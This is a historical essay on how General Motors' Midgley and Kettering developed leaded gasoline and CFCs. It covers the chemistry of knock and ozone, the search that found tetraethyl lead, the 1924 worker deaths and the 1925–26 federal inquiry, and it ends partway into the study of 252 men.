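# Leaded gasoline and chlorofluorocarbons: slow global harms from expert chemistry

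## The products, the people and the basic science

Leaded gasoline and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were two of the most widely used chemical products of the twentieth century. One research group at the American carmaker General Motors developed both within about ten years. Leaded gasoline is motor fuel with a small amount of tetraethyl lead (TEL), an oily liquid that stops engines from knocking. CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The first CFC sold as a refrigerant, CFC-12 or Freon-12, let people keep a refrigerator in the kitchen without the risk of a poisonous or flammable leak.

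Each product worked as its designers intended and took over its market. Between 1930 and 1976 about 90% of American gasoline contained lead, according to the historian Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005). Charles Kettering, the head of the laboratory, wrote in his *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr* that the new refrigerants "completely filled the need for which they were sought". Midgley, who led the work on both products, won the main American medals for chemistry. Governments across the world later withdrew both. Lead from car exhausts had been damaging people's nervous systems, especially children's, and CFCs had been thinning the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The puzzle is how the same capable people could twice achieve what they set out to do and both times cause global damage that took decades to establish.

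Neither withdrawal is quite complete. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). But when the US Environmental Protection Agency finished the American phaseout, it allowed aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment and marine engines to keep using leaded fuel (EPA, 1996), and many small planes still burn it. CFCs come under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, but the treaty does not limit ozone-depleting substances used as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from industry are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

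### Midgley, Kettering and the companies

Thomas Midgley Jr. (1889–1944) trained as a mechanical engineer. His father invented improvements to car tires, and his maternal grandfather invented a type of saw. After graduating from Cornell in 1911, he spent a year as a draftsman at the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio, then worked for his father's tire business until it failed. In 1916 he asked for a job at the Dayton Engineering Laboratories Company (Delco), which Kettering ran. He learned most of his chemistry there. A schoolteacher had interested him in the periodic table, and Kettering recalled that Midgley carried a copy everywhere during his research years.

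Chemists accepted Midgley as a colleague and honored him repeatedly. He received the Nichols Medal for antiknock compounds in December 1922, two months before leaded gasoline went on sale. He later received the Perkin Medal in 1937, the Priestley Medal in 1941 and the Willard Gibbs Medal in 1942, when he also entered the National Academy of Sciences. He chaired the board of the American Chemical Society for ten years and was its president when he died. He lost the use of his legs to polio in 1940. Four years later he died in an apparatus of ropes and pulleys that he had built to lift himself out of bed. Popular accounts usually call his death an accident, but the coroner ruled it a suicide. Scientists first raised the ozone problem about three decades after his death.

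Kettering (1876–1958) had made his name with the electric self-starter, which replaced the hand crank on cars. General Motors absorbed Delco in 1918, and Kettering ran the carmaker's research from 1920 to 1947. His memoir of Midgley is the fullest account of the man, but it is biased in his favor. Kettering writes that Midgley was "like a son or a brother" to him, and he dismisses the public alarm over lead as "the prejudice against the new product". Kovarik, who worked from company memos and letters, is at least as hard on both men as Kettering is fond of Midgley. The two accounts mostly agree on dates and job titles, but readers need to compare them on motives.

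Three large companies brought leaded gasoline to market. General Motors had discovered the additive and held the patent on its use. DuPont, a chemical manufacturer that owned part of General Motors, made it. Standard Oil of New Jersey, the refiner that is now ExxonMobil, contributed its own manufacturing process. In August 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil joined to sell the additive through the Ethyl Corporation, with Kettering as president and Midgley as vice president and general manager. Kettering chose the name, which omitted lead and, as Kovarik points out, invited confusion with ethyl alcohol, a rival remedy for knock. Midgley later became a vice president of Kinetic Chemicals, the company behind Freon, so he helped sell both of his inventions. General Motors and Standard Oil sold the Ethyl Corporation in 1962.

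### Knock, and how lead stops it

In a gasoline engine, the piston squeezes a mixture of air and fuel vapor into the top of the cylinder. A spark lights it, a flame spreads across the chamber, and the rising pressure drives the piston down. As the flame advances, the hot gas behind it compresses and heats the unburned mixture. Knock occurs when some of that mixture ignites by itself, all at once, before the flame reaches it. The pressure jumps, the metal rings, and the engine wastes power and may suffer damage.

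Knock occurs when the last part of the fuel mixture ignites before the flame reaches it. Sutton, in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel*, describes knock as premature ignition, which is easy to misread as ignition before the spark. Engineers before 1916 thought the fuel did ignite before the spark, but Midgley put a pressure recorder on a small engine and found that the pressure jumped after the spark had fired.

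Knock mattered because it capped compression. The harder an engine squeezes its fuel before lighting it, the more work it gets out of each gallon. For an idealized engine the textbook formula is:

efficiency = 1 − 1/r^0.4

Here r, the compression ratio, is the volume of the cylinder before compression divided by the volume after it. The formula gives 43% at a ratio of 4 and 56% at a ratio of 8. Real engines fall well short of both figures but gain from compression in the same way. However, compressing the mixture more also makes it hotter and so more likely to knock. Designers soon reached the limit with the gasoline of the day. Knock held down the power of the American Liberty aircraft engine in the First World War.

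An antiknock additive raises that limit. According to Kovarik, two to four grams of TEL per gallon of gasoline were enough. The molecule is a lead atom attached to four ethyl groups, small clusters of carbon and hydrogen that make the lead dissolve in gasoline. In the heat of the cylinder, the ethyl groups break away and the lead interrupts the reactions that cause knock.

Lead is an element, so combustion cannot destroy it. To keep lead oxide from coating the engine's valves, the manufacturers added a bromine compound, which turned the lead into a form that left with the exhaust. A car in good working order therefore released most of the lead in its fuel into the street.

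### How lead reaches the blood

People breathe in the finest particles of exhaust lead and swallow some of the rest. According to UNEP, leaded gasoline contaminated air, dust, soil, drinking water and food crops, among other things. Gasoline was never the only source of lead. EPA (1973), which announced the US Environmental Protection Agency's first general limits on lead in gasoline, rested on the finding that city children were taking in too much lead from food, water, air, dust and old paint together. By the time the agency issued a much tighter rule, EPA (1985), its administrator was calling leaded gasoline "a major contributor to total lead exposure". Small children are the most vulnerable because they put dusty hands in their mouths, their bodies absorb a larger share of the lead they swallow, and their brains are still developing.

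Lead passes from the lungs and gut into the blood, which carries it to the brain, other organs and the bones. Bone can hold it for decades. To measure exposure, a laboratory tests a blood sample for lead, either by measuring the light that lead atoms absorb or by sorting atoms by mass. The result is the blood lead level, given in micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL), or millionths of a gram in a tenth of a litre. Most of the lead leaves the blood within a couple of months, so the level mainly reflects recent exposure. A low reading in an adult is therefore weak evidence of low exposure in childhood.

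These are very small quantities compared with what was in the fuel. EPA reported that the average gallon of American gasoline in 1973 contained 2 to 3 grams of lead, or about 200,000 tons a year in total. Two grams, evenly mixed, would bring 20,000 litres of blood to 10 µg/dL, though only a tiny fraction of the lead ever reached anyone's blood. Until 1980, according to Kovarik, doctors diagnosed lead poisoning at 80 µg/dL in adults and 60 in children, and a long dispute centered on whether lower levels did harm.

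### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

A refrigerant is the fluid that carries heat out of a refrigerator. Inside the cabinet, the liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates. A compressor then squeezes the vapor and pushes it through pipes on the outside, where it condenses back into liquid and releases the heat into the room. A valve lets the liquid back into the low-pressure side, and the cycle repeats. The fluid must boil at a low temperature, condense under moderate pressure and last for years without breaking down. In the 1920s the usual choices included ammonia, sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, all dangerous if they leaked. CFC-12 did not burn or poison people. It was also so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere could break it down, so what escaped from leaking pipes, scrapped machines and, later, spray cans lasted long enough to drift up to the ozone layer.

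Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, according to *What is ozone, how is it formed*, an explainer from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The ozone layer is the part of the stratosphere where ozone is most concentrated, between about 15 and 35 km up. Even there, only a few thousand of every billion molecules are ozone. If all the ozone in the atmosphere were brought down to the ground as pure gas, it would form a sheet about three millimetres thick.

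That thin supply of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. When it shrinks, more of the ultraviolet band called UVB reaches the surface, as Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery* (2025) explains, and UVB causes sunburn, skin cancer and cataracts. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules, whose loose atoms then join other oxygen molecules. Other reactions constantly destroy ozone, and the balance between the two processes determines how much is overhead. Chlorine and bromine speed up the destruction. From the 1970s to the late 1990s, gases released by humans carried both elements to the stratosphere and reduced the world's ozone.

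### From invention to withdrawal

The histories of leaded gasoline and CFCs mostly overlap. Richer countries ended production of CFCs for ordinary uses at the start of 1996, on the same day the American ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect.

| Date | Leaded gasoline | CFCs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1921 | General Motors' Dayton laboratory finds that TEL stops knock | | Kovarik |
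| February 1923 | First sales | | Kovarik |
| January 1926 | A federal committee finds no good grounds for a ban | | Kovarik |
| 1930 | | Midgley and his colleague Albert Henne publish their paper on fluorine refrigerants | Kettering |
| 1970s | | Global ozone starts to decline | NOAA |
| November 1973 | US sets limits on lead in all grades of gasoline | | EPA |
| 1975 | New US cars have catalytic converters, which need unleaded fuel | | EPA |
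| January 1986 | US limit falls to 0.10 grams per gallon | | EPA |
| 1987 | | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | Treaty text |
| January 1996 | US bans leaded fuel for road vehicles | Production ends in richer countries, with small exemptions | EPA; treaty schedule |
| January 2010 | | Production ends in developing countries, with small exemptions | Treaty schedule |
| July 2021 | Algeria ends the last sales for cars | | UNEP |

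The ozone layer has not fully recovered. The hole that opens over Antarctica each southern spring reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA, which tracks the hole, attributed the extra ozone loss to the weather and still judged the long-term recovery to be on track (NOAA, 2026).

### Delayed harm and diffuse harm

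A delayed harm appears long after its cause. It is hard to see because so much else has changed by then that few people think to look back to where it began. A diffuse harm is small for each person but large in total. Its effect on any one person is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between people, so it shows up only in measurements of large groups.

The first people killed by TEL were workers at the plants that made it. They died soon after exposure, and their deaths made front pages around the world in October 1924. Any harm to drivers and people living beside busy roads would be slower and more widespread, as the federal committee of 1926 recognized. Leaded gasoline had then been on sale for less than three years, and the committee had found no obvious poisoning among garage and filling-station workers, but it warned that longer exposure "may lead eventually in susceptible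 individuals to recognizable lead poisoning".

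## How the search for an antiknock additive found tetraethyl lead

Midgley's pressure recordings of November 1916 showed that knock came after the spark, but not what caused it. He was testing the engine of a small electric generator that Kettering sold for farmhouses. Fire insurers would not let a household store more than a gallon of gasoline, so the generator had to run on kerosene, which made it knock hard enough to crack its pistons.

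*The Early History of Ethyl Gasoline* (Boyd, 1943) reconstructs how Kettering and Midgley explained knock. Boyd, a chemist, joined their team in 1918 and later worked through its files. Kerosene evaporates less readily than gasoline, and Kettering and Midgley supposed that some of it stayed in the cylinder as droplets until the piston began to move down, then vaporized and burned all at once. They thought a dark dye might prevent this, because dark droplets would absorb more heat and evaporate sooner. They had in mind the trailing arbutus, a plant with reddish leaves that blooms before the snow has gone.

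The laboratory had no dye that would dissolve in oil. A chemist named Fred Chase took a bottle of iodine off the shelf and suggested it would probably turn kerosene red. It did, and the knock stopped. Midgley then tried real dyes, but none reduced the knock, however deeply he colored the fuel. Ethyl iodide, which is colorless, did reduce it. So iodine worked through its chemistry, and the theory that had led Midgley to try it was wrong. Kettering describes this as one quick run of experiments, but the earliest ethyl iodide result that Boyd cites from the notebooks dates from April 1918, sixteen months after the iodine test.

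Iodine had shown that a small amount of the right substance could stop knock, but it was not viable as a product. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, cites a 1919 speech in which Kettering called it too expensive and too corrosive.

Wartime work on aircraft fuel disproved the droplet theory. Ethyl ether and butyl alcohol contain the same atoms in the same numbers, arranged differently. Ether evaporates far more easily, so under the droplet theory it should have knocked less, but it knocked badly while butyl alcohol ran well. The group concluded that the structure of a fuel's molecules mattered more than how readily the fuel evaporated.

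### Aniline, selenium and tellurium

The search for an additive resumed in December 1918. Boyd calls the method "cut and try". The men put whatever they could find into the engine and mostly judged the knock by ear. The laboratory's managers were losing patience and, as Boyd understood it, gave Midgley two more weeks. On the second day, 30 January 1919, Boyd tried aniline, an oily liquid used in making dyes. With 3.5% aniline added, kerosene knocked no more than the ordinary gasoline of the time.

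Aniline was the leading candidate for two years, but it was expensive. At DuPont's prices, each percent of aniline added 1.25 cents to the cost of a gallon, so a 3.5% dose added more than four cents. Aniline also began to separate from kerosene a few degrees above freezing, and when only partly burned it made the exhaust stink. Midgley patented an injector that would feed in aniline only when the engine was working hard, which would have cut aniline consumption to about a tenth, but he doubted that humanity, "even to doubling of fuel economy, will put up with this smell".

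By the spring of 1921 the project was again close to being abandoned. Kettering came across a newspaper article about selenium, an element related to sulfur, and asked Midgley to try it. A selenium compound was much stronger than aniline. Kovarik dates the test to 6 April; Ethyl Corporation (1951), in a draft of its own history, gives 11 April. This led the group to try tellurium, a heavier relative of selenium, and diethyl telluride was about 20 times as strong as aniline. But it was impractical despite its strength, because it smelled of garlic and the smell clung to the men so badly that their families and friends kept six feet away.

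Cut-and-try testing also missed effective compounds. In January 1918 a colleague tested diphenylamine and recorded no effect, though later tests found it about one and a half times as strong as aniline. An antimony compound failed in January 1919, though antimony compounds later proved better than aniline. The most serious miss came in February 1919, when the group tried to make a lead compound that would dissolve in fuel. The chemists failed because they used ethyl bromide, where ethyl iodide would have worked. Meanwhile, someone had ruined the temperature probe of a borrowed furnace, and the furnace's owners did not want the team back. Boyd estimates that the episode delayed the work by almost three years.

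### The pegboard

The periodic table arranges the chemical elements so that those in the same column behave alike and the heavier ones are lower down. After the tellurium test, Midgley had several elements that worked, and two of them, selenium and tellurium, were neighbors in one column. He began to suspect that an element's antiknock strength depended on its position in the table. Robert Wilson, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had drawn up a special version of the table. Midgley pasted 20 of its elements, from the columns headed by carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, onto a pegboard and marked each one's strength as the results came in.

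Two changes made the results comparable. The chemists attached the same few carbon-and-hydrogen groups to each element, so the main difference between samples was the element itself. In August 1921, Midgley and Boyd also finished a gauge to measure knock, which they had previously judged by ear. A steel pin rested on a diaphragm in the cylinder, and they measured how much it bounced when the engine knocked.

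Within a column of the periodic table, antiknock strength tended to rise toward the heavier elements. On 28 October the group rated tetraethyl tin highly effective, though it tended to make the fuel ignite too early. Tin is in the carbon column, directly above lead. By Kovarik's count, the decisive tests between late August and early December covered only 16 elements and 24 compounds, with dozens of trials on each.

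In "From the Periodic Table to Production", his 1937 address on receiving the Perkin Medal, Midgley said that the periodic table had guided the later, successful phase of what he called the "fox hunt". The address is limited as evidence because he gave it sixteen years after the event, while accepting a prize for the work. Boyd's records support his claim for the second half of 1921, but they also show that the group had tried to make a lead compound in 1919 with no trend to follow. Boyd explains that the chemists did not try again that year partly because they had "no particular reason" to expect much of lead. After the tin result, the table gave them a reason to attempt a compound that was difficult to make.

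No one knows how many substances were tested before that. The Ethyl Corporation draft reports 143 other substances that reduced knock and 31 that made it worse. An Ethyl sales pamphlet of 1927 put the number tested at 33,000, and one of Kettering's biographers quoted Midgley as saying 14,991. Boyd wrote "too much" beside the figure of 143 in one manuscript. Kovarik, who collected these numbers, could not determine which was right because no public archive holds the daily test notebooks. The German chemist Carl Bosch did not admire the method when Kettering described it to him in 1924, and answered that he could never get his own researchers to work that way.

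### The engine test and the dose

Boyd and a younger chemist, Carroll Hochwalt, ran the first test of tetraethyl lead in early December 1921 while Midgley was in New York. He returned after receiving a telegram, and on 9 December the group repeated the test in front of him. They used kerosene because it knocked more than gasoline and ran more evenly in the test engine.

The chemists planned to compare kerosene containing 1% TEL with kerosene containing 1% and 2% aniline. The leaded fuel was so much better that no comparison was possible, so they diluted it repeatedly. With TEL at one fortieth of 1%, it matched kerosene with 1.3% aniline. Dividing 1.3 by 0.025 gives 52, the source of the company's claim that TEL was 50 times as powerful as aniline. One fortieth of 1% is about one cubic centimeter per gallon. For gasoline in cars, the group settled on two or three times that amount, and later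 sales contracts treated such a dose as equal to blending in 40% benzene.

### Why lead works, and what Midgley believed

TEL acts on the gas that the flame has not yet reached. As that gas gets hotter, its molecules break into reactive fragments. Each fragment can break up more molecules, so the process speeds up until the gas ignites by itself. The same heat breaks TEL apart, because its bonds between lead and carbon are weak. According to Imperial College London's *Tetraethyllead, Pb (C2H5)4*, this leaves fine particles of lead and lead oxide, which slow down certain steps in combustion. The usual explanation is that the reactive fragments are lost on the surfaces of these particles, so the flame reaches the gas before it can ignite by itself.

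Midgley instead believed that knock was a detonation wave, a front of burning that gathers speed as it crosses the cylinder. He had come back convinced of this from an engineers' meeting where DuPont chemists presented photographs of fuel burning in a closed vessel. He thought that energy released when fuel molecules broke down drove the wave, and that some fuels knocked more than others because their molecules released more energy. His group did a great deal of arithmetic on this but got no clear answer. Photographs taken inside running engines later showed the last part of the fuel igniting by itself. Boyd points out that DuPont's photographs had already shown ether doing this, and that Midgley could have drawn the right conclusion from them.

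The wrong theory of knock hardly affected the search for an additive, because the researchers ranked elements on the pegboard by how much knock they stopped in a working engine, which didn't depend on any theory. A weak test of another idea did more damage. Midgley guessed, correctly, that gasoline molecules with side branches would knock less than straight ones. He tested this on a portion of gasoline that probably contained few branched molecules, saw no benefit and dropped the idea. Several years later, other chemists, including Boyd, established that branched molecules do knock less, which offered a way to reduce knock by changing the gasoline itself.

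### Lead deposits and ethylene dibromide

TEL prevented engine knock, but burning it left a grayish-yellow lead oxide that caked the spark plugs and stopped the engine after a few thousand miles. Lead particles also burned holes in valve seats and exhaust systems.

Before bromine, the group tried carbon tetrachloride, a liquid then used in fire extinguishers. It worked fairly well by turning the lead into lead chloride instead of oxide. Bromine, which is just below chlorine in the periodic table, worked better. The first fluid went on sale in February 1923, with bromine built into the lead compound itself. Within weeks Midgley telegraphed from Miami to propose plain TEL with carbon tetrachloride, which would be cheaper and quicker to make. (According to the Ethyl Corporation draft, he was there on vacation; according to Kovarik, he was recovering from lead poisoning.) The laboratory ran a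 Buick for 8,500 miles on the new mixture. After more tests on a bank of twelve engines, it went back to bromine, this time as ethylene dibromide, a liquid with two bromine atoms per molecule.

The company calculated that treating any large share of American gasoline would take 10 to 20 times the bromine the world then produced. In 1925 it spent $360,000 converting a cargo ship into a factory to extract bromine from the Atlantic, where about seven and a half tons of water contain one pound of it. The process worked in a run of about six hours, but the bromine cost about four times the market price. The Dow Chemical Company later found a cheaper method.

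The deposits were a side effect of TEL that the researchers had not taken into account in their search. Kettering says it took about three more years of research after the discovery to solve the problems of using lead in an engine. The company could hardly avoid this work, because the damage appeared within a few thousand miles in the customer's own car.

### Ethanol, benzene and the choice of lead

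Kettering considered two kinds of remedy for knock. Additives such as TEL worked at a few grams per gallon, while blending fuels such as ethanol or benzene had to make up between a tenth and half of the mixture.

Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, was the best at stopping knock in the wartime tests. Midgley again ranked it first, with benzene second, in a 1920 paper listed in *Timeline*, a chronology of leaded gasoline and its alternatives. In October 1921, two months before the lead test, he drove a car with a compression ratio of 7 from Dayton to Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30% alcohol. He told the engineers there that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". The disadvantages he listed were difficult starting and a tendency to separate from gasoline unless the refiner added a binder. Prohibition was another obstacle. In September 1921 the laboratory's manager announced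 that he had "finally managed to secure" some alcohol for experiments, and gave staff lengthy instructions for guarding it.

The company argued against these fuels on the grounds of cost and supply. In its 1951 draft, Ethyl Corporation called TEL, within limits, the cheapest way for refiners to raise gasoline quality. DuPont estimated in 1919 that replacing gasoline with alcohol would take 55 to 60% of the country's sugar and grain. Boyd calculated that all the coal mined in 1920 could yield benzene equal to about a fifth of the gasoline supply. Making alcohol from wood and straw might have spared food crops, but Midgley put its price at $2 a gallon.

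However, the alcohol estimate is for replacing gasoline altogether, and stopping knock took only a blend. By DuPont's own figures, a 20% blend in every tank would have needed 11 or 12% of the sugar and grain, which is a great deal but not absurd. The supply argument is stronger against benzene, because even if every ton of coal had been used to make it, there would have been enough for a 40% blend in only half the country's gasoline.

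Kovarik argues that profit and control of the market decided the matter. As early as 1919, a patent attorney had written to Standard Oil that a company with exclusive rights to an antiknock fuel "could absolutely dominate the entire motor fuel market". General Motors applied for a patent on the use of TEL in April 1922. In March 1923, Midgley told Kettering that they could count on at least 20% of American gasoline sales, at three cents gross per gallon. Kovarik's estimate that this would bring in $60 million a year, most of it profit, is generous. A fifth of eight billion gallons at three cents is $48 million. At DuPont's first price of $2 a pound, the lead in a typical gallon cost about 2.2 cents, so the large profits depended on costs falling.

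The dates also count against the simplest version of Kovarik's argument. Midgley wrote his letter about profits fifteen months after the discovery and a month after sales began, so it explains the hurry to sell better than the choice of lead. Blends could also be patented, since Midgley had applied for a patent on alcohol mixed with gasoline in 1920. Kovarik's own documents show Midgley and Boyd still working on alcohol in 1922. This evidence suggests that Kettering saw lead as a temporary step that would bring in high-compression engines, which could switch to alcohol when the oil ran out. Geologists then expected that to happen within a few decades. Oil proved plentiful and lead profitable, and General Motors and Standard Oil dropped the plan.

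Cost and supply were reasonable grounds for preferring a few grams of TEL to several pints of another liquid. But other remedies for knock existed, although Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that TEL was the only one. In March 1923, six weeks after leaded gasoline went on sale, he had privately advised Navy fliers planning to cross the Pacific to use a blend of gasoline, benzene and alcohol instead, because leaded gasoline caused trouble with plugs and valves. In September 1925 a Standard Oil executive wrote to Kettering that benzene blends already on the market equaled or beat leaded gasoline. By Kovarik's figures, better refining raised the knock resistance of gasoline by 20 to 30 points on the later octane scale, while the usual dose of TEL raised it by about 9.

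In November 1924 Bosch's company showed Kettering a rival additive, iron carbonyl, which is a compound of iron and carbon monoxide. It took about two and a half times as much iron carbonyl to match the effect of TEL, but Kettering calculated that the equivalent of a pound of TEL would cost 70 cents, when TEL itself cost more than a dollar. The sellers called iron carbonyl practically non-poisonous, which was true of the iron it left in the exhaust but not of the liquid. It also coated the spark plugs, and the Americans believed that it wore out cylinders. The Germans denied the wear and sold the additive at home from 1926. Kovarik suspects that the Americans exaggerated the problem and the Germans played it down.

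### What the group measured

The laboratory tested candidates for antiknock strength, cost per gallon, solubility in cold fuel, stability in storage, and effects on spark plugs and valves. This was a narrow-objective search, which ranks candidates by a fixed list of wanted properties and ignores all others, though the laboratory added to its list whenever a fault threatened sales or made the work intolerable, as smell did.

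The search did not examine how much lead left the exhaust pipe, where it settled, how much of it people took in, or how small amounts would affect them over years. Several laboratory workers, including Midgley, had lead poisoning by then, so the group knew that the pure liquid was dangerous to handle. In December 1922 the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, wrote to DuPont's chairman to ask about the risk to the public. The letter reached Midgley, who replied on 30 December that the company had given the question very serious consideration, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded gasoline first went on sale in Dayton five weeks later.

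## The worker deaths of 1924 and the federal inquiry

Doctors knew lead was poisonous long before leaded gasoline went on sale. *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* (Kovarik, 2005) traces the warnings back to the Roman engineer Vitruvius, who wrote that lead fumes spoiled the blood. Benjamin Franklin complained in 1786 that people had long known of lead's bad effects without acting on them. The best recent evidence came from Alice Hamilton, a physician who had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning among Illinois workers and in 1919 became the first woman on Harvard's faculty.

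Much less was known about TEL itself. A German chemist first made it in 1854, but hardly anyone had a use for it before the search for an antiknock additive, and a DuPont manager later described it as "almost a laboratory curiosity". The journalist Kitman (2000), in *The Secret History of Lead*, writes that industry left it alone until the 1920s because of its "known deadliness", but this probably overstates the role of caution.

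According to Kovarik, the companies received specific warnings from Robert Wilson, whose version of the periodic table Midgley had used for his pegboard; Reid Hunt, a Harvard pharmacologist; and Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on poison gas and car exhaust. A chemist with years of experience of TEL described it as "a creeping and malicious poison" and said that one of his thesis examiners had died of it. General Motors asked Henderson to study the additive, but he refused because he wanted more money and independence than the company offered. Midgley himself had already had lead poisoning.

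In late 1922 an official of the US Public Health Service advised against the Service studying the additive itself, arguing that a study might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether the additive was dangerous. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming later explained that the Service also had no money for the work. The US Bureau of Mines took it on instead, under a contract that let General Motors control the results and when they were released.

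### Deaths at three plants

Three plants handled undiluted TEL. DuPont made it at Deepwater, in southern New Jersey. General Motors blended it with bromine compounds in Dayton. In 1924 Standard Oil opened a small plant at its Bayway refinery, across the river from New York City. In the crude early process, workers had to open the reaction vessels between stages and press half-molten lead through grates with their shovels and boots while breathing the vapor.

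| Plant | Deaths | Illness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayton | 2 | About 60 cases, including mild ones | US Public Health Service |
| Deepwater | 10 | No total given | Kovarik |
| Bayway | 5 or 7 | 33 men in hospital | Kovarik |

Kovarik gives both figures for Bayway. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, put the number of deaths at five, as did a General Motors attorney at the time. They also report that 80% of the affected workers had convulsions. Any death count probably misses some of the harm. Joseph Leslie, a chemical operator at Bayway, spent 40 years in a psychiatric hospital while most of his family believed he was dead, and his descendants learned about the accident only in 2005.

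Men had been dying at Dayton and Deepwater since September 1923 without attracting much notice. DuPont engineers visited Bayway in September 1924 and found the precautions there "grossly inadequate". The next month, several Bayway workers became violent and were put in straitjackets. Some hallucinated winged insects and snatched at them. A refinery supervisor told the press that the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. Workers at Bayway already called tetraethyl lead "loony gas", and those at Deepwater called their plant the "house of butterflies".

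TEL did not make people ill in the way doctors expected lead to. Midgley later said his staff in Dayton had watched for the usual signs of chronic lead poisoning, which appeared only after a man was already seriously ill. He called TEL "treacherous" rather than dangerous.

### Midgley's demonstration and the bans

On 30 October 1924 Midgley met reporters at Standard Oil's headquarters in New York. He poured a clear liquid over his hands, dried them with a handkerchief and held a bottle under his nose for about a minute. He said that breathing the fumes briefly could not cause the effects seen at Bayway, but the men there had worked among the fumes day after day. Midgley blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. When reporters pressed him, he admitted that two men had died in Dayton and that more than 50 had been under observation.

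The Bureau of Mines published its results the next day. It had exposed animals to exhaust from leaded gasoline and judged the danger of lead building up in the streets to be "seemingly remote". Hamilton objected that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust accumulate, so the experiment did not test the hazard people were worried about.

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. New Jersey officials closed the Bayway plant in early November, and a grand jury investigated until February 1925 without bringing charges. Sales continued elsewhere until 5 May 1925, when the Ethyl Corporation suspended them to await a federal conference. By then, Americans had bought about 300 million gallons.

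### The conference of May 1925

Cumming called the conference for 20 May in Washington. The New York newspaper The World reported that criticism of the original tests, notably from Henderson, had prompted the inquiry. More than 100 people came from industry, universities, labor groups and health departments. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records that Cumming told them no federal law gave him power over TEL, even if it proved harmful. He could investigate TEL and inform the public, but only states and cities could restrict it.

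The industry's speakers argued that the country needed leaded gasoline and that the factories could be made safe. Kettering said that cars turned only about 5% of the energy in gasoline into useful work, and that engines with higher compression could raise efficiency by at least half. Americans would burn 12 billion gallons that year, so the saving would be large. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive a "gift from heaven" and said that a possible hazard did not justify giving it up. Both men played down the other remedies for knock that their companies had studied.

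Their evidence on the factories was mixed. W. F. Harrington of DuPont admitted that the company had made mistakes in designing its newest plant and that men had died there, but said nobody had shown symptoms since it reopened in March. Robert Kehoe, a physiologist whom General Motors had brought in to look after the Dayton workers, reported that new machinery and ventilation had greatly reduced the danger. Yet 18 of the roughly 100 men employed there since August had shown some sign of poisoning.

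The industry reported no lead poisoning outside the factories. Kehoe had examined 30 drivers, mechanics and gasoline handlers, most of them exposed to leaded gasoline or its exhaust for about two years, and found no signs of poisoning. He had also measured lead in urine and stools from ten exposed men and ten others, but said the results could not show whether the exposed men had absorbed lead from gasoline. Howard said Standard Oil's laboratories and garages had handled the additive for three years without any symptoms the company could detect. Frank Morton, the medical director of Standard Oil of Indiana, had come across about 40 suspected cases, mostly irritated eyes and skin.

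Hamilton urged the companies to abandon lead and look for something else. Boyd, who saw the exchange, wrote in a memoir that Hamilton told Kettering in a hallway that he was "nothing but a murderer". David Edsall, the dean of Harvard's medical school, said that a century of experience with lead dust had already settled whether there was a hazard.

Henderson's public warnings varied in quality. In October 1924 he told reporters that a car with engine trouble on Fifth Avenue could release enough gas to drive passersby mad. He believed that General Motors was selling cars with a second tank for undiluted TEL, a plan the company had dropped in 1922. In April 1925 he made a much better prediction, that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. He also said that year that 999 ordinary physicians out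 of 1,000 would fail to recognize lead poisoning in a patient who had inhaled the metal (quoted in Mielke, Gonzales and colleagues, 2022, *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*).

The two sides disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. Howard wanted evidence of harm before giving up a valuable product, while Hamilton and Henderson thought a known poison should stay out of the streets unless someone showed it was safe there. The conference lasted one day and did not settle the dispute. It asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, to pay for their investigation entirely from public funds, and to get their findings by 1 January if possible.

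### The study of 252 men

William Howell, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins, chaired the committee, and Edsall and Hunt were among its members. At the end of June the committee put James Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, in charge of the fieldwork. Leake did not have time to follow people from their first exposure, so he looked for men who had already spent a long time around leaded gasoline, and found them in Dayton and Cincinnati. His team did all the examinations there in 15 days that October and November.

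The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) contains Leake's study and the committee's report. The study's 252 subjects were all adult men. The team tested their stools for lead and checked their blood under the microscope for stippling, the dark specks that appear in red blood cells when a person has absorbed lead.

| Men examined | Number | Signs of absorbed lead | Clear cases of lead poisoning |
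|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 | 12% had stippled cells | 0 |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 | 12% had stippled cells | 0 |
| Garage and filling-station workers, unleaded | 21 | Somewhat more than drivers | 0 |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded | 57 | More again; 15% had high stool lead | 0 |
| Workers in two factories with lead dust | 61 | Over 90% had stippled cells; over 80% had high stool lead | 14 |

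("High" here means more than 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash left after burning the sample.)

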